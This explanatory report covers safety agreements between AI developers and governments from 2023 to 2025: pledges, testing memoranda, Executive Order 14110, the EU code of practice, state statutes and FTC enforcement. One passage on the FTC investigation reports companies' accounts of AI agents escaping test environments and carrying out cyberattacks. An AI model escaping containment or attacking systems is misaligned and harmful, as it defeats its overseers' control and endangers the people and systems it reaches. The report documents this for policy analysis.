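# Safety agreements between AI developers and governments, 2023 to 2025: how voluntary commitments and regulatory agreements were structured

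## Who negotiated, over what, and in what order

In safety agreements with governments, the companies that build the most capable AI models agree to test those models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and misuse, and tell officials or the public what they find. Between 2023 and 2025, governments obtained some of these undertakings as voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires and no regulator enforces as such. They obtained others through binding regulation, where a law sets the duty and an authority can investigate and penalise a breach.

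The main public parties were the US and UK governments, the European Union and, later, the states of California and New York. They negotiated with a small group of firms: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic; Google, including its laboratory Google DeepMind; Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI; and, less consistently, Meta and Amazon. Talks started within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when the United States had no statute on such models and the EU was still negotiating its own.

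### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, as OpenAI's GPT-4 did in the spring of 2023. Each agreement defines the term differently. The White House text of July 2023 covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which, read literally, excludes every model already on the market. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, quotes this definition.

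An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, gives models cybersecurity tasks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time by late 2025, up from about 10% in early 2024. In red-teaming, people try to make a model behave harmfully so that the developer can find faults before release. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that outside experts had red-teamed GPT-4 for disinformation, hateful content and information about weapons.

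A safety framework is a published document in which a company sets out which severe risks it tests for, the level of risk at which it acts (the threshold), and what action it takes. For example, a company might write that it will not release a model able to coach a novice through making a pathogen until it has safeguards that block such help. Twelve companies published frameworks in 2025, according to the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025), which presents findings from the independent International AI Safety Report.

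Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Laws use it to decide which models they cover. For example, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed reporting duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Training compute is a rough guide to danger at best, but a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the finished model.

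### The arrangements in order

In the table, a memorandum of understanding is a signed statement that the parties intend to cooperate, which normally does not legally bind them to do so. A code of practice is a detailed document that companies may sign to show that they meet existing legal duties.

| Date | Arrangement | Parties | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2023 | White House meeting | US government; chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | opening talks, with no agreed text |
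| 12 June 2023 | Early-access promise | UK government; Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | a promise of model access, announced in a speech |
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments | US government; Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | a shared list of eight voluntary promises |
| 26 July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | the companies' own safety body |
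| 12 September 2023 | White House commitments, second round | US government; eight more companies, among them IBM and Nvidia | a similar voluntary list |
| 30 October 2023 | US executive order on AI | US president; developers of the largest models | a presidential order with reporting duties |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 code of conduct | G7 governments; addressed to developers | voluntary international guidance |
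| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit | 28 countries and the EU; leading AI companies | a declaration on frontier risks and a plan for government testing |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | UK and South Korea; 16 companies at the announcement | a promise by each company to publish its own safety framework |
| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | EU; providers of AI on the EU market | binding regulation, phased in over several years |
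| 29 August 2024 | US testing agreements | US AI Safety Institute; Anthropic, OpenAI | memoranda on access for evaluation |
| February to December 2025 | UK memoranda | UK government; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others | non-binding statements of cooperation |
| 10 July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | European Commission; companies that choose to sign | a way to show compliance with the AI Act |
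| 29 September 2025 | California's SB 53 | California; large frontier developers | a statute on safety frameworks and incident reports |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | New York; large frontier developers | a second state statute on similar lines |

Eight of the fifteen rows fall within a six-month period, three of them in a single week. The American order and the G7 code came out on the Monday, and around 150 representatives of governments, industry and academia met at Bletchley Park on the Wednesday and Thursday, according to Forrester's *The UK AI Safety Summit*. Statutes on frontier models came later, and in the United States the states passed them, not Congress.

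### May to July 2023

The first contacts concerned cybersecurity. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reports that Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies in April 2023 and urged them to consider watermarking, a hidden signal that identifies content as AI-made.

On 4 May the talks moved up to the chief executives. The White House (2023) readout lists Vice President Kamala Harris and nine senior officials, including the commerce secretary and the national security adviser, opposite Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Biden joined briefly. They discussed how open companies should be with policymakers and the public, how to check that AI systems were safe and worked, and how to protect those systems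 from attackers. The executives agreed that more safeguards were necessary but committed only to keep engaging with the administration.

Harris put more pressure on the companies in public than the readout suggests. In her *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (2023), she said that they had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products, and that she and Biden were prepared to advance new regulations and support new legislation. She also said she looked forward to "the follow through" in the coming weeks. The administration could not order the companies to test their models, but it could ask them to and leave them uncertain about what Congress would do if they refused.

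Three weeks later, Microsoft's president published *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), which described the company's plan as partly a response to the White House's call for commitments and offered several, including an annual report on the transparency of its AI services. By 20 June, senior White House officials were meeting two or three times a week on AI, and staff were working on "securing commitments from leading AI companies", according to an official quoted in MeriTalk's *Biden Preps to Develop Decisive Actions on AI*. FedScoop reported that the administration also consulted Brazil, India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and other governments on the draft commitments. Seven companies announced the commitments at the White House on 21 July.

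Britain moved faster and asked for less. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) on 12 June, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". That phrase was the entire public text of the agreement. Sunak did not specify which models it covered, whether "early" meant before release, or what would happen if a company declined. A week later The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. By September the government's AI taskforce was calling the same promise "deep model access", a stronger claim. Without written terms, outsiders could not tell which description was right.

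### What each side wanted

Above all, governments lacked expertise. In the first progress report of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that when he arrived in June, a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience in the field. Eleven weeks later, the team had more than 50 years of combined experience. Hogarth said he was in a hurry because, without a neutral third party to run evaluations, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Yet the people who could do the work came largely from the field they were to examine. His recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and AI safety groups, and one of his first outside partners, the non-profit ARC Evals, had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

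Sunak's announcement was meant to provide access to the models, without which expertise was of little use. He also used the speech to pitch for investment, and he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Because the government hoped to attract the companies it proposed to supervise, it had some reason to prefer agreement to compulsion.

In Washington, no law backed the companies' July pledge. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told NPR that day that the administration would use "every lever" it had to make the companies keep their promises, but conceded that "we do need legislation." *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (Michigan Public, 2023), which includes the interview, also reported that the White House had no exact plan for making a company keep its commitments.

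The companies themselves asked for regulation. Altman told senators in May that the government should consider licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", together with incentives for full compliance. He wanted flexible rules, with experts and organisations from many sides regularly updating the standards. Smith's paper also proposed licences for highly capable models, and a new agency to run the system. A single, predictable federal regime would appeal to a firm about to spend heavily on its next model, as would a role in writing the standards.

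O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, reported smaller competitors' fears that the cost of compliance would push out everyone but the richest early movers. Altman's threshold partly addresses this concern, since most small firms would never build a model that reached it, but it would not help a start-up that planned to build one. In the end, none of the fifteen arrangements in the table created a licence for frontier models.

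Credibility was easier to obtain because OpenAI had already tested GPT-4 for more than six months, used outside red-teamers, and had the Alignment Research Center, ARC Evals' parent organisation, do a preliminary evaluation of whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. By promising outside testing, OpenAI was therefore agreeing to continue something it already did, though a White House official told reporters that some of the July promises would change what companies did. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, hoped the pledge would "create a model for other governments to follow".

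Five days after that pledge, four of the seven signatories founded the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, set three goals for the first year: identifying best practices, advancing safety research (beginning with a public library of evaluations), and building secure channels for companies and governments to share information about risks. Membership was open to organisations that developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to safety, and would take part in joint projects. The founders would fund and run the Forum through an executive board. They promised an advisory board with members from diverse backgrounds and said they would consult civil society and governments on the Forum's design. Ee and O'Brien noted that Amazon, Meta and Inflection did not join at first; Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

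The Forum had features of both a safety body and a lobby. In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, Confino (2023) asked Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard and has written a book on lobbying, which it was. Fagan expected lawmakers to treat the Forum cautiously but still use it, because only the companies knew how they had built their systems. "Regulators will always be behind," he said. He held policymakers responsible for resisting undue influence, since only they can make rules. That division of labour is reasonable if policymakers have staff who can tell good technical advice from self-serving advice, but Hogarth's department had just one such person at the start of the summer.

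Unions, civil rights groups and consumer advocates mostly took no part in the negotiations, but officials heard from them separately. The White House held listening sessions with union and civil rights leaders, and on 20 June Biden met a group of critics in San Francisco, including Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, according to Fortune (2023). Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that corporate leaders belonged in the conversation but "should not be leading" it.

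Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and the American and British trade union federations, signed an open letter to Sunak calling it "a closed door event". *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reproduces much of the letter. The signatories objected to the agenda as much as to the guest list. They wanted to discuss people fired by an algorithm or profiled for a loan, while the organisers had invited companies to discuss catastrophic risks from future models. Some groups did attend, and they asked for regulation of "well-established harms" in CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023).

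The agenda was broader than the letter implied. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records that one roundtable dealt with harms to democracy, civil rights and equality, and that participants in another, led by a British minister, concluded that company policies were "just the baseline" and did not replace regulation. The guest list is harder to defend. The AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* counts three civil society representatives at the table on the second day, including Amba Kak, executive director of the institute, a research group critical of the industry's power.

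In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), Kak welcomed the companies' new promise to let governments test models before release, but doubted that it would last. She asked why a developer would change a product in ways that hurt its profits. She called the consensus between companies "fragile" and expected it to stay so until lawmakers wrote it into national regulation.

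## Choosing the legal form: pledge, agreement, order, code or statute

The national regulation that Kak wanted would need a statute, the strongest legal form available. Between 2023 and 2025 governments also used pledges, testing agreements, codes of practice and a US executive order. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can impose duties on companies only through powers that Congress has already granted.

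| | Pledge | Testing agreement | Executive order | Code of practice | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | nobody in law; the companies that make it, in reputation | normally nobody in law; the signatories, in reputation | federal agencies, and companies through an existing statute | signatories by choice; the law behind it binds every covered company | every company it covers |
| Who can enforce it | no one directly | no one in court | the agency that the president instructs | the regulator under the law behind it | the authority that the legislature names |
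| Penalty | bad publicity | bad publicity, loss of cooperation | whatever the existing statute provides | penalties under the law behind it | whatever the legislature sets |
| How a company leaves | by announcement, or by quietly stopping | by giving notice or letting it lapse | it cannot | by withdrawing its signature, though the legal duty remains | by leaving the market or staying under the threshold |
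| Speed of making and changing it | weeks or months | months | weeks to sign, months to put into effect | about a year, with revisions that leave the law alone | often years, for amendments too |
| After a change of government | stays on record, perhaps with no official interested in it | depends on the new government's interest | a new president can revoke it in a day | lasts as long as the law behind it | lasts until the legislature repeals it |

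### A skipped test under each form

Pledges, agreements, orders, codes and statutes can all contain the same duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release and report the results. For example, a developer racing a competitor would breach this duty if it released a model without checking whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon.

If a company breaks a pledge to test its models, probably nothing happens at first, because nobody outside the company knows. The companies that signed the White House commitments promised internal and external red-teaming for biological, cyber and other risks. But Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House created no mechanism to monitor them. If an employee or a journalist reveals the omission, officials can criticise the company in public.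 The company can reply that the July 2023 commitments didn't cover its model because it was no more powerful than those already on the market.

A testing agreement gives officials earlier warning because staff at the British or American institute expect to receive the model and notice when it does not arrive. They cannot delay the release, but they can complain, tell ministers or end the cooperation, which would deprive the company of some goodwill and free expert testing. These agreements also cover a slightly different duty, since they provide for the government's tests and normally leave the company's own tests to the company.

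Under Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, the developer would have had to tell the Commerce Department about the model and hand over the results of any relevant red-teaming it had done. This wording is narrower than the testing requirements that a Mercatus Center paper describes, because it covered only tests the developer had chosen to run. A company that had run no biological tests could arguably have complied by truthfully leaving that part of its report blank. Officials would at least have seen the gap and could have asked about it.

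Skipping a test is harder to defend under the EU code of practice. By signing, a company accepts a detailed account of how to meet the AI Act's duty to evaluate the riskiest general-purpose models. If it then skips a test, the European Commission has evidence of a breach of the Act, which it can investigate and penalise. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duty and must show in some other way that it complied.

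A statute can make it unlawful for a developer to skip a safety test. Legislators can require the test directly or, as California did in SB 53, require each company to follow the safety framework it writes. Under the second approach, a regulator has to establish what the company committed to in its framework before finding a violation.

Legislators could also forbid release until an agency approves the model. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how American courts would treat such a rule. They conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation, partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic or political importance. They think a carefully drafted approval system would probably survive a free-speech challenge. They worry more that an agency's rulemaking procedures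 may be too slow for AI.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden had no statute on frontier models, so he relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents prepare American industry to supply the national defence. The Act allows the president to obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect their premises and take sworn testimony. It expressly covers studies of what the country's industrial base can do. In section 4.2 of his executive order (Federal Register, 2023), Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start using this power on AI developers.

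The order applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". In outline, these were large general-purpose models that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden set interim thresholds in training compute:

- more than 10^26 operations for any model;
- more than 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

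Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre with fast internal networking. A cluster running at that speed would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to train a model at the general threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they never use a cluster's full theoretical speed.

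Developers had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), how they guarded those weights, and the results of red-teaming based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until NIST wrote that guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. One could read the requirement to report results under NIST's guidance as an implied duty to run the tests, but Biden did not state one explicitly.

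The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handled the reports, sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. It did not propose a permanent system until September. Under its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email the bureau every quarter if it planned a reportable training run or cluster in the next six months. The bureau would send back questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fill any gaps in its answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop emailing the bureau.

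The reporting requirement would have affected few companies. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It also acknowledged that the general threshold was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use", so Biden had in effect set it for the next generation of models.

The choice of statute meant that the bureau had to justify an AI safety measure as a matter of defence supply. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment would come to depend on these models, and that the government needed to know whether the models were available, reliable and secure. The Act also made companies' answers confidential, so a company could have complied fully with the order without the public learning anything. The White House commitments, by contrast, included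 a promise of public reporting.

President Trump rescinded the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The bureau had closed public comments on its proposed rule only three months earlier. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could order a similar survey. Trump's 2026 order on frontier models relies on voluntary cooperation and does not require licensing.

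Wang and colleagues note that the company pledges of 2023 were not withdrawn with the order. The companies had made the promises themselves, so Trump had no legal document to cancel. The weakest form therefore formally outlasted a much stronger one, but the officials who had collected the pledges were gone, and no statute required their successors to ask about the pledges.

### How a promise can acquire legal force

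Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. The FTC can treat a broken promise to consumers as deception even if the company made the promise voluntarily. It has brought numerous cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, an analysis the law firm Kelley Drye published after the July 2023 announcement of the White House commitments, makes the case for applying Section 5 to them. Executives had affirmed the commitments in public, and several companies had repeated them on their own websites.

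Vague wording only partly protects companies, because the FTC considers the overall impression a statement makes on a reasonable consumer. Kelley Drye thought the promise of internal and external testing was already specific enough to enforce. But none of the precedents it cites concerns AI safety, and it concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have seldom ruled on the reasoning.

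To act against the developer in the example, the FTC would have to show that the company led consumers to believe it tested its models, that this was untrue, and that the claim mattered to them. The last point could be hard to prove, since someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails may never have thought about biological weapons tests. For a first offence, the usual result is an order governing the company's future conduct, with fines only if the company breaks it. A developer could also avoid such a case by openly dropping its testing promise before the next release, since it would then not be deceiving consumers about that release.

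A deception case fits the FTC's recent priorities. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach" in which the agency has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies for false claims about them.

The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September, after Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported that AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) noted that the news came a day after technology leaders signed the 2026 White House accord on controls and audits.

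Two weeks later the FTC subpoenaed both companies, as its spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands ran to more than 50 pages each and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). The marketing materials matter because a deception case compares what a company told its customers with what its internal records show. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It was still gathering evidence then and had not accused either company of breaking a safety pledge.

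State attorneys general have also filed lawsuits. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally under its deceptive-practices law. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" as part of a marketing campaign that the state considers misleading. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that the state also alleges that OpenAI evaluated its GPT-4o model for one week and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

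In October, at least eight more states were suing under their own consumer laws, alleging among other things that OpenAI had misled people into thinking ChatGPT underwent adequate safety testing. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Much of the states' case concerns harm to children and dangerous advice, so they could win without a court deciding what a promise to test for catastrophic risks requires.

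Enforcement under section 5 of the FTC Act depends on officials choosing to act, and their priorities change. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a government body on AI. In 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy that would treat hidden ideological steering of a model's answers as possible deception. A different commission could apply section 5 to skipped safety tests or ignore them.

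A contract gives each party the right to sue if the other breaks it. A government department or large business could make a safety test a condition of buying access to a model, then cancel or claim damages if the developer skipped it. Normally only the buyer could enforce that condition, so a member of the public endangered by the model would have no claim under the contract. This route remains largely theoretical for the frontier safety pledges.

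Securities law similarly lets investors sue over false statements that affect the value of their shares. If a company's prospectus described safety tests that it had not run, shareholders who lost money could have a claim. This became more important in October 2026, when Anthropic began pitching investors on one of the largest share offerings in history. The disclosures reported so far are warnings about risk. Anthropic warned in its filing that it would probably remain a target of disproportionate government scrutiny, and it has said that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

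### Whether to start with a soft form

A pledge is quicker to produce than a rule or a statute. The White House published one eleven weeks after its first meeting with the chief executives. The Commerce Department took more than ten months after Biden's order to publish even a proposed rule. The EU's AI Act was under negotiation before ChatGPT appeared and entered into force only in August 2024.

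The state of the science in 2023 was an even better reason to wait before legislating. Biden's order had to rely on whatever tests companies had already run, because NIST still had 270 days to write its guidance on red-teaming. A legislature acting that autumn would have had to either prescribe tests that experts had not agreed on or leave the choice to the companies. Wang and colleagues argue that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and pursue aims other than minimising legal risk. Companies can also follow the same voluntary text in countries with different legal systems, and the Seoul commitments, for example, needed no vote in any parliament.

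The main argument against soft forms is that a company can skip the test with few consequences. It may claim to take part while changing nothing, or do part of what it promised in a way that no outsider can check. The public may still believe that the company is doing a lot, which could weaken the pressure for a law. Even a well-meaning company may struggle, because voluntary measures are less likely to change how its suppliers and the wider market behave. A developer is also most tempted to skip a test when it fears losing to a rival, which is when skipping does the most harm. Under a pledge, it then has only the risk of bad publicity to weigh against lost sales.

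On balance, a pledge was a reasonable way to start in the summer of 2023, because the realistic alternative in Washington was no agreement. That justification weakens as testing methods improve and companies have more money at stake. Drafters can prepare for this by defining the model, the test and the report precisely enough for legislators to copy the definitions, and by setting a review date. The companies promised to keep the White House commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but the text set no deadline for those regulations.

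## Writing a shared list of promises: the White House commitments of 2023

Few of the commitments in the White House list of July 2023 were precise enough for a legislator to copy. The document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, consists of a preamble, clauses on duration and scope, and eight commitments grouped under safety, security and trust. Each commitment has a one-sentence headline and a paragraph of explanation, and most of the firm undertakings are in the explanations.

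The White House published the 2023 commitments. In August 2026, leading AI companies agreed at another White House meeting to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, but officials did not plan to release its text, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

### The eight commitments

The table separates actions that someone with the right access could check from aims that a company could pursue for years without succeeding or failing.

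| Commitment | Checkable acts | Aims |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | test every major public release in scope, with outside experts; publish the procedures | advance research on safety and on how models reach their decisions |
| Information sharing | set up or join a forum for shared standards | "work toward" sharing information on risks with companies and governments |
| Model weights | limit access to staff who need it; run a programme to detect insider threats | keep the weights in an "appropriately secure" environment |
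| Outside reports of flaws | offer bounties, contests or prizes, or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty | encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses |
| Marking AI content | add a watermark or a record of origin to audio and images; build a tool that recognises the company's own output | work with industry towards a common technical framework |
| Public reporting | publish a report on every significant new model in scope | none |
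| Societal risks | none | "prioritize" research on bias and privacy; protect children |
| Society's greatest challenges | none | support AI research on problems such as climate change and cancer; support education |

The commitment on red-teaming is the most detailed. Companies agreed to give significant attention to five subjects: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; a model's use of tools and physical systems; its ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as discrimination. The commitment does not specify how much testing to do or who the outside experts should be. Michigan Public reported that some of the companies planned to have their systems tested at the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas that August, but it found no clear outline of who would carry out other outside checks or how they would be selected.

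Officials described this testing more firmly than the companies promised it. CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the July fact sheet with notes by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In the fact sheet, the companies commit to testing their systems "before their release", but in the commitment itself they promise a testing regime "for all major public releases" without mentioning timing. Ee and O'Brien noticed that the companies also did not explain how the results would affect a release, for example whether senior staff had to see them first. A developer could learn that its model helps novices make a pathogen, describe the tests in its report, and release the model without breaking the commitment as written.

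On information sharing, the companies firmly committed only to setting up or joining a forum, such as the Frontier Model Forum. According to the text, such a forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and threats, but the companies did not promise to share anything in particular with it. Ee and O'Brien thought White House backing might still help, because researchers had worried that antitrust law would limit safety cooperation between competitors.

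The promises on model weights are firm, but only an employee or an auditor could tell whether a company restricts access as it should. Tim Fist, one of the CNAS researchers, pointed out that companies had a financial reason to guard their weights anyway, because a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars to train. The commitment also covers only proprietary and unreleased weights. According to the fact sheet, companies should release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered", which Fist's colleague Paul Scharre called "a gaping hole". Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Meta had just released Llama 2 for download, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day.

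Companies agreed to mark AI-made audio and images, but not text. Caleb Withers, also of CNAS, considered this a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems mainly produced text, though he acknowledged that paraphrasing could defeat a text watermark. The promise applies only to systems introduced after a company has developed its watermarking system, and the companies set no date for developing one, so a company that never finished its watermark would never have to apply it.

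Public reporting is the easiest promise to check, because anyone can see when a report is missing. For each significant new model in scope, the company should publish its safety evaluations, the model's main limitations, its effects on societal risks and the results of adversarial testing. Companies can leave out evaluations of dangerous capabilities if they judge that publishing them would be irresponsible.

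The last two commitments are so broad that a company could not clearly break them. Companies "commit generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy, among other things. They also agree to support the use of AI to address society's greatest challenges, which firms that sell AI to hospitals and energy companies already had good reason to do.

### How long the promises last

The companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. They stated only an intention, which they could change, and did not specify whose regulations would count. The EU's AI Act is a foreign law for the American signatories, although they sell in Europe. California's SB 53 covers safety frameworks and incident reports but not watermarks. A company could argue that such a law ended all the commitments, or only those it overlapped with.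 Critics could reply that a state law ended none of them, because the companies had made them to the federal government.

In March 2025 Anthropic removed the commitments from its website, according to the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour them. By July 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub linked the company's testing, security and public reporting to later texts, chiefly the G7 code of conduct and the Seoul commitments, rather than to the 2023 White House list. None of this amounts to a withdrawal, but it does suggest that newer promises can gradually replace one that has no end date, without the company ever having to say whether the older one still applies.

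### Which models the promises cover

Under the July scope clause, commitments that mention particular models apply only to models beyond the "current industry frontier". A new model would have to surpass models such as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. When more companies joined in September 2023, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) replaced the industry frontier with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

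To see the effect of this change, suppose everyone measures capability on a single scale, and the best model on the market scores 100. A company whose own best model scores 80 plans to release one that scores 95. Under the July wording, the company has not committed to red-teaming the new model or publishing a report on it, because the model scores below the best on the market. Under the September wording it has committed to both, because the model scores above the company's own best. The table adds three other cases.

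| Case | Best released model | Company's own best | New model | July wording | September wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A follower catches up | 100 | 80 | 95 | exempt | covered |
| A follower takes the lead | 100 | 80 | 105 | covered | covered |
| The leader releases a cheaper model | 100 | 100 | 98 | exempt | exempt |
| A company keeps its strongest model private | 100 | 120 | 110 | covered | exempt |

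The September wording is better in the first case, because a model scoring 95 could be nearly as dangerous as the leading model and come from a company with less experience of testing. It is worse in the last case, because the July clause compares a new model with *released* models, while the September clause compares it with the best model a company has *produced*. Read literally, the September clause would let a company that had built a model scoring 120 for internal use release one scoring 110 without testing it, even though it would be the most capable model on the market.

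Another problem is that the word "current" in the July clause is ambiguous. It could mean current in July 2023, so that every later model stronger than GPT-4 would be covered. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* describes the list as applying to "the next generation" of models, which fits this reading. "Current" could also mean current at the time of each release, so that only models stronger than any already released would be covered. This second reading would exempt a new model that was stronger than GPT-4 but weaker than the best model released by then.

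Neither version includes a way to measure overall power. A model could be unusually good at biology but mediocre at everything else, and a company could reasonably treat it as exempt. Fist noted this gap for narrow systems but defended it, arguing that too many organisations could build such systems for the White House to have obtained promises from all of them.

The scope clause also affects some commitments more than others. The promises on red-teaming, model weights, outside reports of flaws, watermarks and public reporting refer to models or systems in scope, while those on information sharing, societal risks and society's greatest challenges do not. Almost all the promises that can be checked therefore apply only to the most powerful new models, but the broader aims apply whatever models a company builds. The July list committed a company whose models never surpassed the frontier to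 little more than those aims.

This may be why the White House changed the clause in September. The new signatories included Adobe, IBM and Salesforce, which were unlikely to build a model stronger than GPT-4 and so would have promised very little under the July wording. The September document does not mention the seven earlier signatories, so it is unclear whether the new clause replaced theirs.

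### How the text came about

The administration chose voluntary promises partly because it feared that regulation would take too long. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) reported this on 9 June and quoted Zients as saying that companies were "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now". Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, described the result as "a bridge to where we need to go". *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* (Diamond, 2023) reports that officials and companies worked out the text in a back-and-forth that began with the May meeting. The White House also consulted experts on AI safety and ethics from outside the industry.

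Reed said that officials had pressed the companies to make the commitments "as robust as possible". He had in mind social media, where he thought technology companies had made a mistake a decade earlier by warding off any oversight. He also expected outside red-teaming to prepare the way for a government regulator or licensing body that could eventually take over the testing. In the preamble to the list that the companies signed, White House officials called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

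Officials acknowledged that some companies were already doing some of what they promised. Most had internal red teams, for example. According to Diamond, the new element was a promise by all seven to let outside experts test their systems before release. Public accounts of the talks describe the meetings and the officials' aims in much more detail than the bargaining over wording, so it is hard to tell which phrases the companies asked for.

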